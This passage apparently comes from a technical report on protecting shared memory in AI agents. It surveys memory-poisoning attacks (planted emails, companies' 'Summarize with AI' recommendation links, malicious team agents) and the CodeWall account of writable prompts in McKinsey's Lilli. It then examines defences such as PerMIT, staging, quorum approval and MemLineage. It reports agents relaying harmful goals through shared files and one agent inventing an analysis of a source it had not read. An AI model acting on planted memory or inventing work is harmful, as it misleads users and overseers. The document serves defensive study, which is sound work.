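For Gemini, the success rate did not decline steadily as the number of intervening sessions grew. The attacker in these tests was strong, with full knowledge of the assistant's system prompt and memory design, and software that refined each email over as many as 40 rounds against a copy of the assistant. For GPT-5, the researchers reused emails written for the smaller model, so the lower rates may reflect a better model, less suitable emails, or both.

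Other 2026 results also vary widely. For *PerMIT*, a design for protecting agent memory, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on two newer open-weight models. Without defences, the highest attack success rates were 40% for Qwen-3.6-27B and 75% for Gemma-4-31B. A banking test for *MemLineage* had six cases, too few to estimate a rate. A standard attack on a recent model succeeded in one of them, and in all six after the researchers deliberately made the setup vulnerable.

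In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one hostile passage in a tool's output and followed it through five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna among other models. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the passage to the memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%. They also found that such content can survive in two ways. The original entry can stay in memory, or the agent can retrieve it, act on it and save a record of what it did, which leaves a copy even if the original is deleted.

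A company that tests its assistant one conversation at a time can miss these problems. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents remained vulnerable to content planted in one interaction and triggered in another, even when they resisted attacks within a single interaction.

Planted content can come from an agent inside the team as well as from an outsider. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a malicious agent on a team leaves a false record in the memory of past collaborations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this attack succeeded 79.5% of the time, while earlier insider attacks reached at most 18.1%. The false records did damage even when the malicious agent took no part in the later task, so revoking its role would not have undone the harm. The attack was less effective when the team's software processed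 past records selectively before reusing them.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) has documented attempts outside the laboratory, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites carry a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour that company in later conversations.

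Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons is advertised as a way to win mentions in AI answers.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people got a biased recommendation. It found that results differed between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. Microsoft also sells the email security product it recommends searching with to find such links. Still, the evidence shows that ordinary marketing departments with no hacking skills think it worthwhile to write to an assistant's memory.

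Access control can do little here, because the user is signed in, the request comes from her browser, and she is allowed to add to her own memory. The damage is normally limited to her because the memories are personal. On a support site with a shared collection of solved cases, one click could affect everyone. The router company can prevent this particular attack by having its assistant ignore any text that arrives in a link.

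### Contamination without an attacker

A shared memory can mislead people even when they are all honest and correct. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and saves the exchange. Another user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so.

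The experiments used GPT-4o with two kinds of shared state. In one, a medical agent retrieved saved examples from two databases. In the other, an agent in a Slack workspace saw the full history of everyone's conversations. One user's harmless conventions changed another user's results in 60% and 71% of trials on the medical databases and in 57% on Slack.

The researchers wrote the conventions by hand, paired each with related tasks where it could cause an error, and kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without it. Those percentages therefore don't estimate how often such errors happen in an office. They show that once a misleading convention is in the store and a related question arrives, the agent misapplies it more often than not.

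Yang, Li and colleagues then had a model rewrite each exchange before saving it, to remove personal preferences and local definitions. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the medical databases. The medical agent's memory also holds program code, where a convention can survive after the model has cleaned up the text.

At the router company, a support worker might tell a business customer that her contract allows 60 days and record this in a note. If the nightly job copies the note without mentioning the contract, the assistant may offer 60 days to everyone, even though the original note was accurate and the support worker had permission to write it.

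Keeping each user's memory separate would prevent this, but not a slower kind of drift. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how one person's everyday conversations with a personal agent can gradually change its saved state until it handles security-related decisions in ways the person never intended.

### What roles and separate paths would have changed

The table compares these cases under three controls. "Stops" means the control blocks the write or the harm. "Narrows" means it limits who or what the write can affect.

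| Attack or failure | Roles | Separate query and write paths | Separate memory for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants passages in a store that only editors may change | Stops it | Stops it | No effect, because everyone shares the articles |
| An outsider plants passages in a public source that the company copies | Misses it | Narrows it to the index, leaving articles, prompts and access rules intact | No effect, because everyone shares the index |
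| MINJA: a user plants false records by asking questions | Misses it | Stops it if no conversation can reach the shared memory, otherwise misses it | Narrows it to accounts the attacker controls |
| Trojan Hippo: an email plants an instruction for later | Misses it | Misses it, because the assistant needs to write to memory | Misses it, because the memory is the victim's own |
| Recommendation poisoning | Misses it | Misses it | Narrows it to the person who clicked |
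| A malicious agent on a team | Narrows it to the memory its role may change | Misses it, because the agent's job includes writing | Narrows it to users the agent works for |
| Contamination between honest users | Misses it | Stops it if no conversation can reach the shared memory, otherwise misses it | Stops it |

Roles work well in the first row because the attacker has to write to the store herself. In the other rows, an authorised person or program does the writing, and a role can at best limit how far the write reaches.

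Separate memories are much better at preventing leaks between users than at keeping out false content. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated users in which an agent searched one pooled memory and returned other people's entries. Splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the results each prevented these leaks. Ownership checks suit this problem because the only thing wrong is who receives the entry. They don't stop the Trojan Hippo attack, because the hostile entry belongs to the user who retrieves it.

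Limiting an agent to the operations its current task needs could stop the Trojan Hippo theft even after the hostile entry is in memory, because giving tax advice doesn't require sending email. The system would have to set that limit before it searches the memory, and the limit prevents only harm that requires a tool. It wouldn't stop a support agent from telling a customer a false return window, because answering customers is part of every support task.

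The surest protection against MINJA is to give conversations no route into shared memory. The router company would have to drop its nightly job, and the assistant would no longer learn from solved cases unless an editor turned them into articles. The company would also have to look for other routes. Lin and colleagues report a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files instead.

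## Deciding when stored content may be trusted

The forum post about a 60-day return window got into the router company's index because the ingestion service had permission to add it. To keep such claims away from customers, the company also needs an endorsement step, in which a person or program decides whether to trust the content itself. There are two models for organising this step, both older than the web.

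### Biba, and Clark and Wilson

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a US research organisation, proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. If $i(s)$ is the level of program $s$ and $i(o)$ the level of data $o$, the strict version of his model has two rules:

$$\text{read}(s, o) \implies i(o) \geq i(s) \qquad\qquad \text{write}(s, o) \implies i(o) \leq i(s)$$

A program may read only data at its own integrity level or above, and write only data at its own level or below. Low-integrity content therefore cannot flow into high-integrity data, no matter how many programs handle it.

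Suppose the router company treats published articles as high integrity, and drafts, customer reports and forum posts as low. The agent that handles mistake reports has to read those reports, so it runs at the low level. It can write a draft changing the return window, but it cannot write to the published article.

An editor cannot approve that draft, because she may not read it at the high level or publish it at the low level. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest data it has read. This suits language models well, because anything in a model's context can affect its output. But an agent that has read one customer message can no longer write to anything trusted.

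In a 1987 paper, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model based on business accounting. People can change trusted data only through procedures that someone has certified to leave the data valid, and the system keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which data. The model also requires separation of duty and a log, and it bars whoever certifies a procedure from running it. A certified procedure may accept untrusted input if it either turns the input into valid data or rejects it.

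This gives the draft a way to become trusted content. The company would certify one publishing procedure and let nothing else write to the published articles. The procedure takes a draft, confirms that a second editor has approved it, and either publishes or rejects it. An accounting procedure can partly check its own work because debits have to equal credits. But no calculation can establish whether the return window is 14 days or 60, so the publishing procedure's reliability depends on the editor who approves the draft.

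### Staging

The article system already keeps drafts out of the search index and stops editors from approving their own. Engineers call this pattern staging, and it works for anything a shared store might hold:

1. Anyone with permission to propose, including an agent, submits an entry to a separate staging store. The answering service has no credential for that store, so a hostile draft cannot reach a customer's conversation.
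2. The system records who proposed the entry, where the text came from, and a hash of it.
3. A different principal sees the exact text, including any hidden characters, beside the version it would replace. She accepts or rejects it.
4. The publishing service recomputes the hash and copies the entry to the shared store only if it matches the approved one.
5. The ingestion service indexes entries from the shared store and nowhere else.

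The hash prevents someone from getting a harmless draft approved and then changing it. The publishing service should also check that the published article has not changed since the proposal. Otherwise an old draft that fixes a typo could bring back the 30-day return window.

Forum threads and solved cases can go through the same steps, but reviewing them takes time. If 200 cases close each day and a reviewer spends one minute on each note, she needs more than three hours a day. The company could reduce this by leaving notes in their own cases and staging only those that the nightly job selects for sharing. It could also postpone approving an entry until an agent needs it.

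### How PerMIT isolates untrusted memory

*PerMIT*, by Jiang and colleagues at Stony Brook University and AWS AI Labs, postpones approval in this way. It lets untrusted content into an agent's memory but keeps that content away from the model that makes the decisions. The only trusted content is what the user typed and exact text that an approver has confirmed. Web pages, files, all tool output and anything the user pastes are untrusted.

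The design uses two models. The *protected model* plans the work and calls tools, but it cannot read untrusted entries. The *quarantined reader* can search and read them, but it has no tools. When the reader finds something, the protected model receives an *opaque handle*, a reference that stands for the text without revealing any of it.

The protected model works with memory through seven operations:

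| Operation | What it does | What the protected model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves a note that the protected model composed | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Looks up an entry | The text if the entry is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the reader write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
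| Confirm | Asks the approver to accept exact text for a named tool, or for use in reasoning | The decision, and access to the text if the approver accepts |
| Evict | Deletes one of the user's entries | An acknowledgement |

A search that finds nothing returns the same kind of handle as one that succeeds. If the replies differed, an attacker could influence the protected model by controlling which searches found nothing.

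In the paper's example, a user asks her agent to email her dentist's phone number to her sister. An earlier web search saved the number, along with an instruction an attacker had planted on a page. The protected model asks for the dentist's contact details, receives a handle, and calls the email tool with the handle as the message. A gate in front of the tool stops the call and shows the approver the exact text to be sent, its source, and the user's request. If the reader picked out the planted instruction, the approver can reject it. If the text is just the phone number, the approver accepts it, and PerMIT saves a trusted copy for use with the email tool. The original entry stays untrusted. Later emails can include the number without another approval, but using it with a different sensitive tool would require a new one.

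### What the theorems prove

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Under one, *Action Integrity*, every input to a sensitive tool, such as the recipient of an email, is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what she accepted for that tool, whatever the attacker does. The theorem assumes that PerMIT labels entries correctly by source, never alters a stored entry, and displays the real text. It also assumes that when the user accepts a value for a tool, she intends it to go to that tool.

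*Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that start with the same trusted memory and have the same typed input, random choices and schedule. Their untrusted content may be completely different. Let $\text{DT}$ be the full record of what the system displayed and what the approver decided, and $\text{Beh}$ the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

$$\text{DT}(\rho_1) = \text{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \text{Beh}(\rho_1) = \text{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

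If an attack changes what the protected model does, it must also have changed something in the display record, so investigators have one log to search. Unlike Action Integrity, this theorem holds even if the approver makes mistakes.

The researchers used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check the single-user core of both theorems for runs of any length. The proofs about approval by a community, and some of the reasoning about batches of entries, are only on paper.

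A proof about a design does not guarantee that the software follows the design. The same paper describes a rival defence that should have blocked outgoing email once an agent had read untrusted content. With the model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks got through under each of two memory designs, because the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component while the email-sending tool checked another.

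Neither theorem guarantees that approved content is true. If an approver accepts "60 days", PerMIT treats it as trusted from then on. Approvals also cover single values rather than whole transactions, so a user who has approved the recipient of one email and the text of another has, in effect, let the agent send that text to that recipient. Action Integrity concerns inputs, so it does not cover a tool that takes none, such as a button that rebuilds the whole index.

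### Results on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, the benchmark in which an email plants an instruction for a later session. They ran 20 attacks against each setup. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean over seven capabilities, so it drops to zero if the agent loses any one entirely. Each cell below gives usefulness out of 100, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

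| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable archive, no defence | 82, 0% | 67, 10% | 54, 80% | 99, 20% |
| PerMIT, approver accepts everything | 96, 0% | 91, 10% | 90, 10% | 86, 0% |
| PerMIT, approver is always right | 96, 0% | 91, 0% | 90, 0% | 86, 0% |
| PerMIT, the model approves its own requests | 90, 0% | 87, 0% | 89, 0% | 79, 0% |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model approves | 77, 0% | 78, 0% | 50, 0% | 80, 0% |

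Isolation provided most of the protection. Even when the approver accepted everything, at most two attacks in 20 succeeded, because the protected model never read the planted instructions. The other approvers therefore had few dangerous requests to judge, so the absence of successful attacks is only weak evidence that they judge well. With no successes in 20 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The researchers also did not tailor the planted text to fool the approver, and they list such attacks as an open question.

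PerMIT lowered GPT-5.4's usefulness score from 99 to 86 with a perfect approver and to 79 when the model approved its own requests. The other three models scored higher with PerMIT than with the undefended archive, but PerMIT also replaced the search method, so the approvals may not have contributed to the improvement. Comparisons within PerMIT are cleaner because only the approver changes. Replacing a perfect approver with the small Qwen model cut Kimi's score from 90 to 50.

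### Approval by a community

If every user has to approve the same article separately, they repeat one another's work. PerMIT can avoid this by counting each approval as an endorsement of a shared entry. Once enough people have endorsed the entry for a given tool, others can use it with that tool without approving it themselves.

In the tested version, the quorum was 10 endorsements, with at most one per identity. A single qualifying rejection freezes the entry's progress and sends the entry to a panel. The panel consists of the next eligible people who need the entry and have no recorded decision on it, so nobody appoints its members. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and 12 rejections remove it from the shared store. The panel needs at most 31 verdicts to reach one of these totals. In the meantime, anyone can still use the entry after approving it personally.

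A bad entry can win approval by collecting 10 endorsements before anyone objects, or by surviving a panel. Suppose each honest reviewer catches a bad entry with probability at least $q$, the quorum is $N$, and the attacker controls $f$ identities, one of which is eligible for the panel. The chance of success in one attempt is then at most

$$(1-q)^{N-f} + \sum_{h=19}^{30} \binom{30}{h} (1-q)^h q^{30-h}$$

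The first term is the probability that all the honest endorsers miss the problem, and the second is the probability that at least 19 of the 30 honest panel members miss it. With $q = 0.6$, $N = 10$ and $f = 2$, the terms are about 0.07% and 0.83%, or 0.9% together. A larger quorum would barely help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the panel. The researchers simulated attack strategies over five billion attempts, and none exceeded the bound.

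The limit applies to each attempt, and an attacker can reword a false entry and resubmit it as new content. PerMIT restricts how many entries an identity may submit, but the risk still grows with each version submitted.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A smaller panel shows how much depends on reviewers having different blind spots. If five independent reviewers each wrongly accept 10% of bad entries, a majority accepts

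$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

If all five reviewers make the same mistakes, the majority accepts 10% of bad entries, and the other four reviewers add nothing. Partly shared mistakes also limit the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose 5% of bad entries fool everybody, and the reviewers' other mistakes are independent, so that each still accepts 10% overall. The majority then accepts about 5.1%, and no number of extra reviewers would bring that below 5%.

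PerMIT's bound has the same weakness. It assumes that each new honest reviewer has at least a 60% chance of catching a bad entry even after all earlier reviewers have missed it. A very convincing forgery would break that assumption. In PerMIT's simulations, correlated errors made bad entries more likely to win approval and the panel more likely to remove good ones. PerMIT addresses this by drawing reviewers from different groups of users and different models. The tested rules required endorsers from at least two groups.

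Their largest experiment did not follow this advice, since each community of 12 to 90 agents ran on a single model family. The agents worked through simulated telecom support tasks, saved what they learned and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers submitted 12 hostile entries, and the communities approved none. This is encouraging, but with only 12 attempts, the true approval rate could be as high as 22%.

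They then gave the shared knowledge to a fresh agent and scored it on 24 new tasks. These are the results for communities of 90:

| Model | No shared knowledge | Everything the agents saved | Only community-approved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 88% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79% | 90% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 96% | 100% | 97% |

Approved knowledge raised scores across all community sizes, and the gains were statistically significant for Claude and Kimi but not for GLM-5. Every model scored higher still with unfiltered knowledge. Claude scored eight percentage points lower with approved knowledge than with unfiltered knowledge, probably in part because approval kept only 48 of the 71 entries. The experiment did not attack the unfiltered store, so it did not measure how much approval improved safety. In a separate test on banking tasks, where agents could already look up what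 they needed, the shared knowledge made no detectable difference.

A community also has to be large enough to settle its disputes. With 12 agents, no panel could reach 20 acceptances, so a disputed entry stayed frozen. The router company has only a few editors, so it would do better with ordinary staging. The firm that sells the assistant to 40 companies might find enough reviewers among those companies' staff, for entries that all 40 may read.

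### Wrongful rejections and fake identities

Reviewers can also reject good entries. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, a good entry has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of collecting 10 endorsements in a row. Nearly two-thirds of good entries could therefore go to a panel, even without an attacker.

Jiang and colleagues anticipated this, so a rejection freezes an entry instead of deleting it. Each identity can start only one dispute over an entry per period, and if panels keep overturning a person's rejections, that person temporarily loses the power to start disputes. When reviewers accept 90% of good entries, panels almost never remove a good one.

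The reviewers in the single-user tests were less accurate than that. Models reviewing their own requests rejected 3% to 14% of the legitimate ones, and the small Qwen models rejected 5% to 34%. If panel members independently rejected 30% of good entries, a panel would remove about 19% of good entries. The company should therefore measure false rejections on its own content before it lets models vote.

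An attacker with 10 free accounts could also supply the votes herself and reach the quorum without persuading anyone. The researchers limit their guarantees to systems where getting an identity takes money or effort, or where an outside service vouches for it. They count every identity the attacker will ever control, so she gains nothing by building up trusted accounts slowly. But the quorum's protection weakens quickly as that number rises. With two false identities, eight honest reviewers have to miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.07% at $q = 0.6$. With eight false identities, only two have to miss it, and the probability is 16%. If anyone with an email address can register on the router company's support site, customers' votes should not count there.

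### Tracking what an entry came from

*MemLineage* lets the model read untrusted entries and intervenes only when the model attempts a sensitive action. Each writer signs its entries, and a tamper-evident log records them. The system also links each new entry to the entries that were in the model's context when it was written, to record what a summary drew on.

Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. Entries have a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside). A new entry $c$ takes the highest risk level among its parents $p$ whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

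$$\text{risk}(c) = \max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p, c) > \tau] \cdot \text{risk}(p)$$

This resembles the looser version of Biba's model, except that the level is attached to the entry instead of the program. If an agent summarises a forum post and later summarises that summary, the second summary keeps the outside label as long as every link is strong enough. If the agent tries to send money or email based on that entry, a gate can block the action, ask the user, or replace the suspect value with one from a trusted source.

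In scripted tests that involved no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks, while the full MemLineage system stopped all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. In a small live test, an agent summarised an outside document into memory and acted on the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In the banking test with the deliberately vulnerable agent, MemLineage stopped all six attacks. The agent completed only two of the six tasks when the gate could only refuse, and four when the gate could replace an attacker's payment details with those on a trusted bill. Saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, negligible next to a model call.

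The method depends on recording the links correctly. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. Suppose a model gives the first summary a weight of 0.9 and each later one 70% of the previous weight. The fifth link then has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the entry loses its outside label and the forbidden action goes through. An attacker can also benefit if the agent saves a summary without declaring its source. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents, but it also blocked a legitimate email that the user had asked the agent to remember.

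*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, reports less favourable results for MemLineage. It compares its own design with an adapted version of MemLineage on 2,700 synthetic tasks. On the tasks with poisoned memory, the adapted version allowed forbidden actions in 22% of cases, while the paper's own design allowed none. However, the adapted version reproduced only MemLineage's core idea and applied its check only to high-risk actions. An agent with no shared memory scored 34% on the same measure, so the measure also counts forbidden actions that the poison did not cause. The paper's tests of its own design with parts removed are more useful. Without trust scores, the design still allowed no forbidden actions on the poisoned tasks, but without the final check before each action, it allowed them in 35% of cases. Ranking suspicious entries lower in search results did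 little good by itself.

A more basic limitation for the router company is that MemLineage counts answering a question from an outside document as harmless, so the assistant could still tell customers about the 60-day return window. To prevent this, the company would have to treat every answer about its policies as a sensitive action or keep unapproved claims out of the shared store.

### Human ratification and approval fatigue

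A program cannot test every decision about shared memory. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that every shared memory selects what survives, if only by default. A system can save everything, apply automatic tests, have a model enforce written principles, or ask a person to ratify each entry. They recommend automatic tests where the goal is measurable and ratification where it depends on judgement. Each agent's private notes and current task records do not need ratification. Rejected proposals stay on file with the reasons, so reviewers can see what has already failed.

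Cuadros and colleagues draw their evidence from one running system with one person ratifying entries. Before the rules existed, a file of automatic memories held three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. Afterwards, the store contained 12 event records, 10 of them ratified, and 8 ratified principles. Ratification did not stop agents from making things up. One invented an analysis of a source it had not read, and the operator then adopted a principle that agents should abstain instead of guessing. Cuadros and colleagues do not claim that their approach works better than the alternatives, because they had nothing to compare it with. They also concede that a human ratifier can become a bottleneck, be biased, or lack the knowledge to judge an entry. How several ratifiers should settle a disagreement is still an open problem.

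The bottleneck becomes a security problem when tired people approve whatever appears, as Supabase warned about tool calls. In *PerMIT*'s tests on harmless tasks, the gate required roughly one decision per task. At that rate, the router company would need about 1,000 decisions a day for its 1,000 daily questions.

Jiang and colleagues reply that people need to approve a given text only once for each tool, and that sharing approvals reduces the number further. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut the average number of required approvals by 38%. When one decision covers many items, they advise keeping the batch small, because people may not read every item displayed. The log also shows which approval let a bad entry in. However, they did not measure how long people took or how their accuracy held up over a day. PerMIT also does not limit how often it may ask about a text that the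 user has already rejected, so the user could eventually give in and approve it.

The router company can save its editors' attention for entries that other customers will see, such as the solved cases.

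## Controlling changes to prompts, roles and policies, and undoing bad writes

The router company's editors decide which solved cases other customers see, but its administrators decide who is an editor. An administrator who wanted the assistant to promise a 60-day return window could manage it without persuading a reviewer. For example, she could:

- make herself an editor and approve her draft from a second account
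- remove the rule that a second editor must approve each draft
- switch the answering service to an index she has filled herself
- write the 60-day window into the system prompt

Changing the prompt is the quickest way to change the assistant's answers. The next customer who asked about returns would get the new answer, and an editor who checked the articles would find nothing wrong. Anyone who can change roles, access rules or prompts can bypass every other limit, so changes to these settings need the strictest control in the system. This is practical for the company because the settings change far less often than case notes.

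### Writable prompts in McKinsey's assistant

In March 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, reported a flaw in Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. According to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall's attack agent started without a login and gained read and write access to Lilli's whole production database within two hours.

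The agent found public documentation for more than 200 API routes, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database. It handled the search terms safely but copied the field names straight into a database command, which let an attacker run other commands through SQL injection.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request, changing how the assistant answered, what it cited and what it refused to do. CodeWall does not say its agent changed any prompts, and describes its testing as limited to confirming the flaws.

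McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. McKinsey did not comment on the prompts. The flaw is therefore well established, but the claim about write access to prompts rests on CodeWall's account, and CodeWall benefits from making its product look effective.

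If CodeWall's account is right, a route for saving searches had enough access to rewrite the assistant's instructions. Giving that route a database account that could only add rows to the search log would have prevented this, even with the same bug. Security researchers Rehme, Piontek and Marx, who took up the subject after the McKinsey reports, argue that the worst flaws in company AI assistants are often in the surrounding infrastructure and unrelated to prompt injection.

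### Administrative roles and two-person approval

So far the router company has had a single administrator role. It can divide that role by what each person needs to change:

| Role | Changes she may propose | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Access administrator | Who holds which role | Another access administrator |
| Policy administrator | What each role may do | An access administrator |
| Assistant administrator | System prompt, model settings and tool list | Another assistant administrator |
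| Auditor | None, but she can read all the logs | Not applicable |

An assistant administrator can then improve the prompt but cannot make herself an editor. A small company may not have enough staff for all these roles, but it can still require two people for every change.

Suppose the company has three administrators, and each account has a 1% chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year, independently of the others. If any administrator can act alone, the chance that an attacker gains control of the access rules is

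$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3.0\%$$

If every change needs two administrators, the attacker has to control at least two accounts, and the chance falls to

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

The real improvement would be smaller, because a phishing email that fools one administrator may well fool another. The two-person approval rule also has to cover changes to itself, or one administrator could turn it off and then make any change alone.

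Software that holds changes for approval may not check that two people were involved. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for operations on agent memory, includes an interface for approving or rejecting pending writes. But all reviewers use the same access token, so the interface cannot tell them apart by their credentials. An optional feature also learns which kinds of change a reviewer always approves and eventually lets them through without review. This might save time on routine notes, but it would be dangerous for access rules, because someone could submit a series of harmless changes until the software stopped requiring approval.

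### Emergency access

Two-person approval can cause trouble at night. Suppose a faulty prompt change makes the assistant promise every customer a refund, and only one administrator is awake. The company can give her an emergency role that works as follows:

1. She states a reason and signs in again, and the system alerts the other administrators.
2. The role expires after an hour. The system compares the time with the expiry on every request, so the limit does not depend on a clean-up job that might fail.
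3. She can switch the assistant off or restore the last approved prompt, but she cannot write a new one.
4. Another administrator reviews what she did the next morning.

The third step matters because her changes remain after her access expires. If the emergency role let her assign roles, she could give herself a permanent one before the hour ended. Permission to restore old prompts also needs a limit, since an older version may lack an important correction. The FINOS control on index changes addresses the same danger for a whole index.

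### Prompts and policies in version control

The company has already moved its prompts, settings and access rules to a separate database. It would do better still to keep the master copies in a version-control repository, the kind of system programmers use to track changes to code. A prompt change would go through these steps:

1. An administrator proposes the change, and the repository shows the old and new text side by side.
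2. A second administrator approves that exact text.
3. An automated program runs the authorisation tests and a set of sample questions.
4. A release service publishes the approved version and its hash. No other service can write to the place where the answering service reads its prompt.
5. The answering service checks the hash whenever it loads the prompt. If the hash doesn't match, it keeps using the last approved version and raises an alert.
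6. The service logs the prompt version with every answer.

Under this arrangement, a flaw like the one in Lilli would not let an attacker change the prompt, because the prompt would no longer be in the website's database. The repository also records every approved version. CodeWall says prompts rarely have access controls, version history or integrity checks, but it gives no figures.

The repository's settings then become part of the administrative path, because anyone who can turn off the review requirement can change anything in the repository. A coding agent that can merge its own changes could also change the prompt or the access rules, so the company should treat it as an administrator or, preferably, take away its right to merge.

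### Revoking a person's access

When an editor leaves the company, removing her role may not end her access immediately. Suppose her sign-in session lasts eight hours, the article system reuses access decisions for ten minutes, and her agent has a token that expires in five minutes. If the article system copied her roles into the session when she signed in, she could keep editing for up to eight hours. To prevent this, the company has to end her sessions, clear the saved decisions and cancel her tokens as soon as it removes the role. It also has to replace any shared keys she knew.

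Ding and colleagues warn that a cached credential can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse. They propose a rule that authority may narrow over time but must never silently broaden again. Restoring a backup can easily break this rule. If the company restores last month's access rules to fix a mistake, it also restores the departed editor's role. It should reapply all revocations made since the backup before putting the restored copy into use.

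### Revoking content

The company may also need to withdraw content, such as the old 30-day returns policy. Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it for the record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such a mark stops agents from using the entry. They gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it, then asked an ordinary question. An agent received whatever the memory system returned and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

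Two of the systems returned the revoked policy along with its replacement. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so only after the researchers turned off its usual filter. Both ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Shen and colleagues attribute this to its more absolute wording, so the ranking might differ for policies phrased in other ways. Across nine models and 1,620 trials for each defence, agents took the unsafe action this often:

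| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the agent chose | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked entries before the agent sees them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was outdated. The filter had that information and used it before any text reached the model.

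However, the filter works only if the old policy is marked as revoked. When the researchers announced the policy change in ordinary prose and left the systems to work out what it replaced, three of the five systems did not mark the old policy as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six, but Zep did not make the mark available to the application. The article system should therefore record explicitly which version each change replaces, instead of leaving a model to infer it.

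Summaries make revocation harder, because a summary can repeat content from a source that its reader is no longer allowed to use. In *MAP-Graph*, every derived entry gets only the permissions that all its sources share, and the system checks the entry's ancestry again before an agent acts. In 450 synthetic tasks where someone had withdrawn access to a source, Wang and colleagues found that MAP-Graph never allowed the forbidden action, while seven simpler designs allowed it in 23.8% to 47.6% of tasks. As in the poisoning tests, memory did not cause all of these failures, since an agent with no long-term memory allowed the action in 39.8% of tasks.

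Deletion has to cover summaries and also, as Ding and colleagues list, embeddings, cached prompts and any other copies. They point out that many systems only lower a memory's ranking over time, so the right query can still retrieve it. To delete the old returns policy, the router company has to check every index partition and the cache of recent answers.

### Records that make recovery possible

To undo a bad write, the company needs to know what changed, what the entry said before, and which other entries and answers were based on it. It has to collect this in advance, in three forms.

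An *append-only log* accepts new records but no edits or deletions. In *memorywire* this is only a convention in the code, because anyone who can write to the database file can also delete log records. The router company's log already has its own add-only credential. The company can also chain the records together with a hash function $H$. If $e_i$ is record $i$, the log stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

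Changing one record then changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that its ordinary administrators cannot change.

*Versioned entries* keep the old text after each change, so they may still contain personal data that a customer has asked the company to delete. Such requests are easier to honour if personal text is kept outside the log, because the company can then delete it without breaking the chain of hashes.

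*Provenance links* connect each entry to the entries it came from. If an entry turns out to be false, the links show what else to check, which signatures such as those in *MemLineage* do not. Margalit and colleagues reconstructed all 50 derivation chains they tested in MemClaw. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that, when someone deletes or invalidates a memory, the system also record what triggered the change, the evidence against the memory, the claims and actions it affected, and the steps taken to recover.

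### Detecting tampering with Agent Memory Guard

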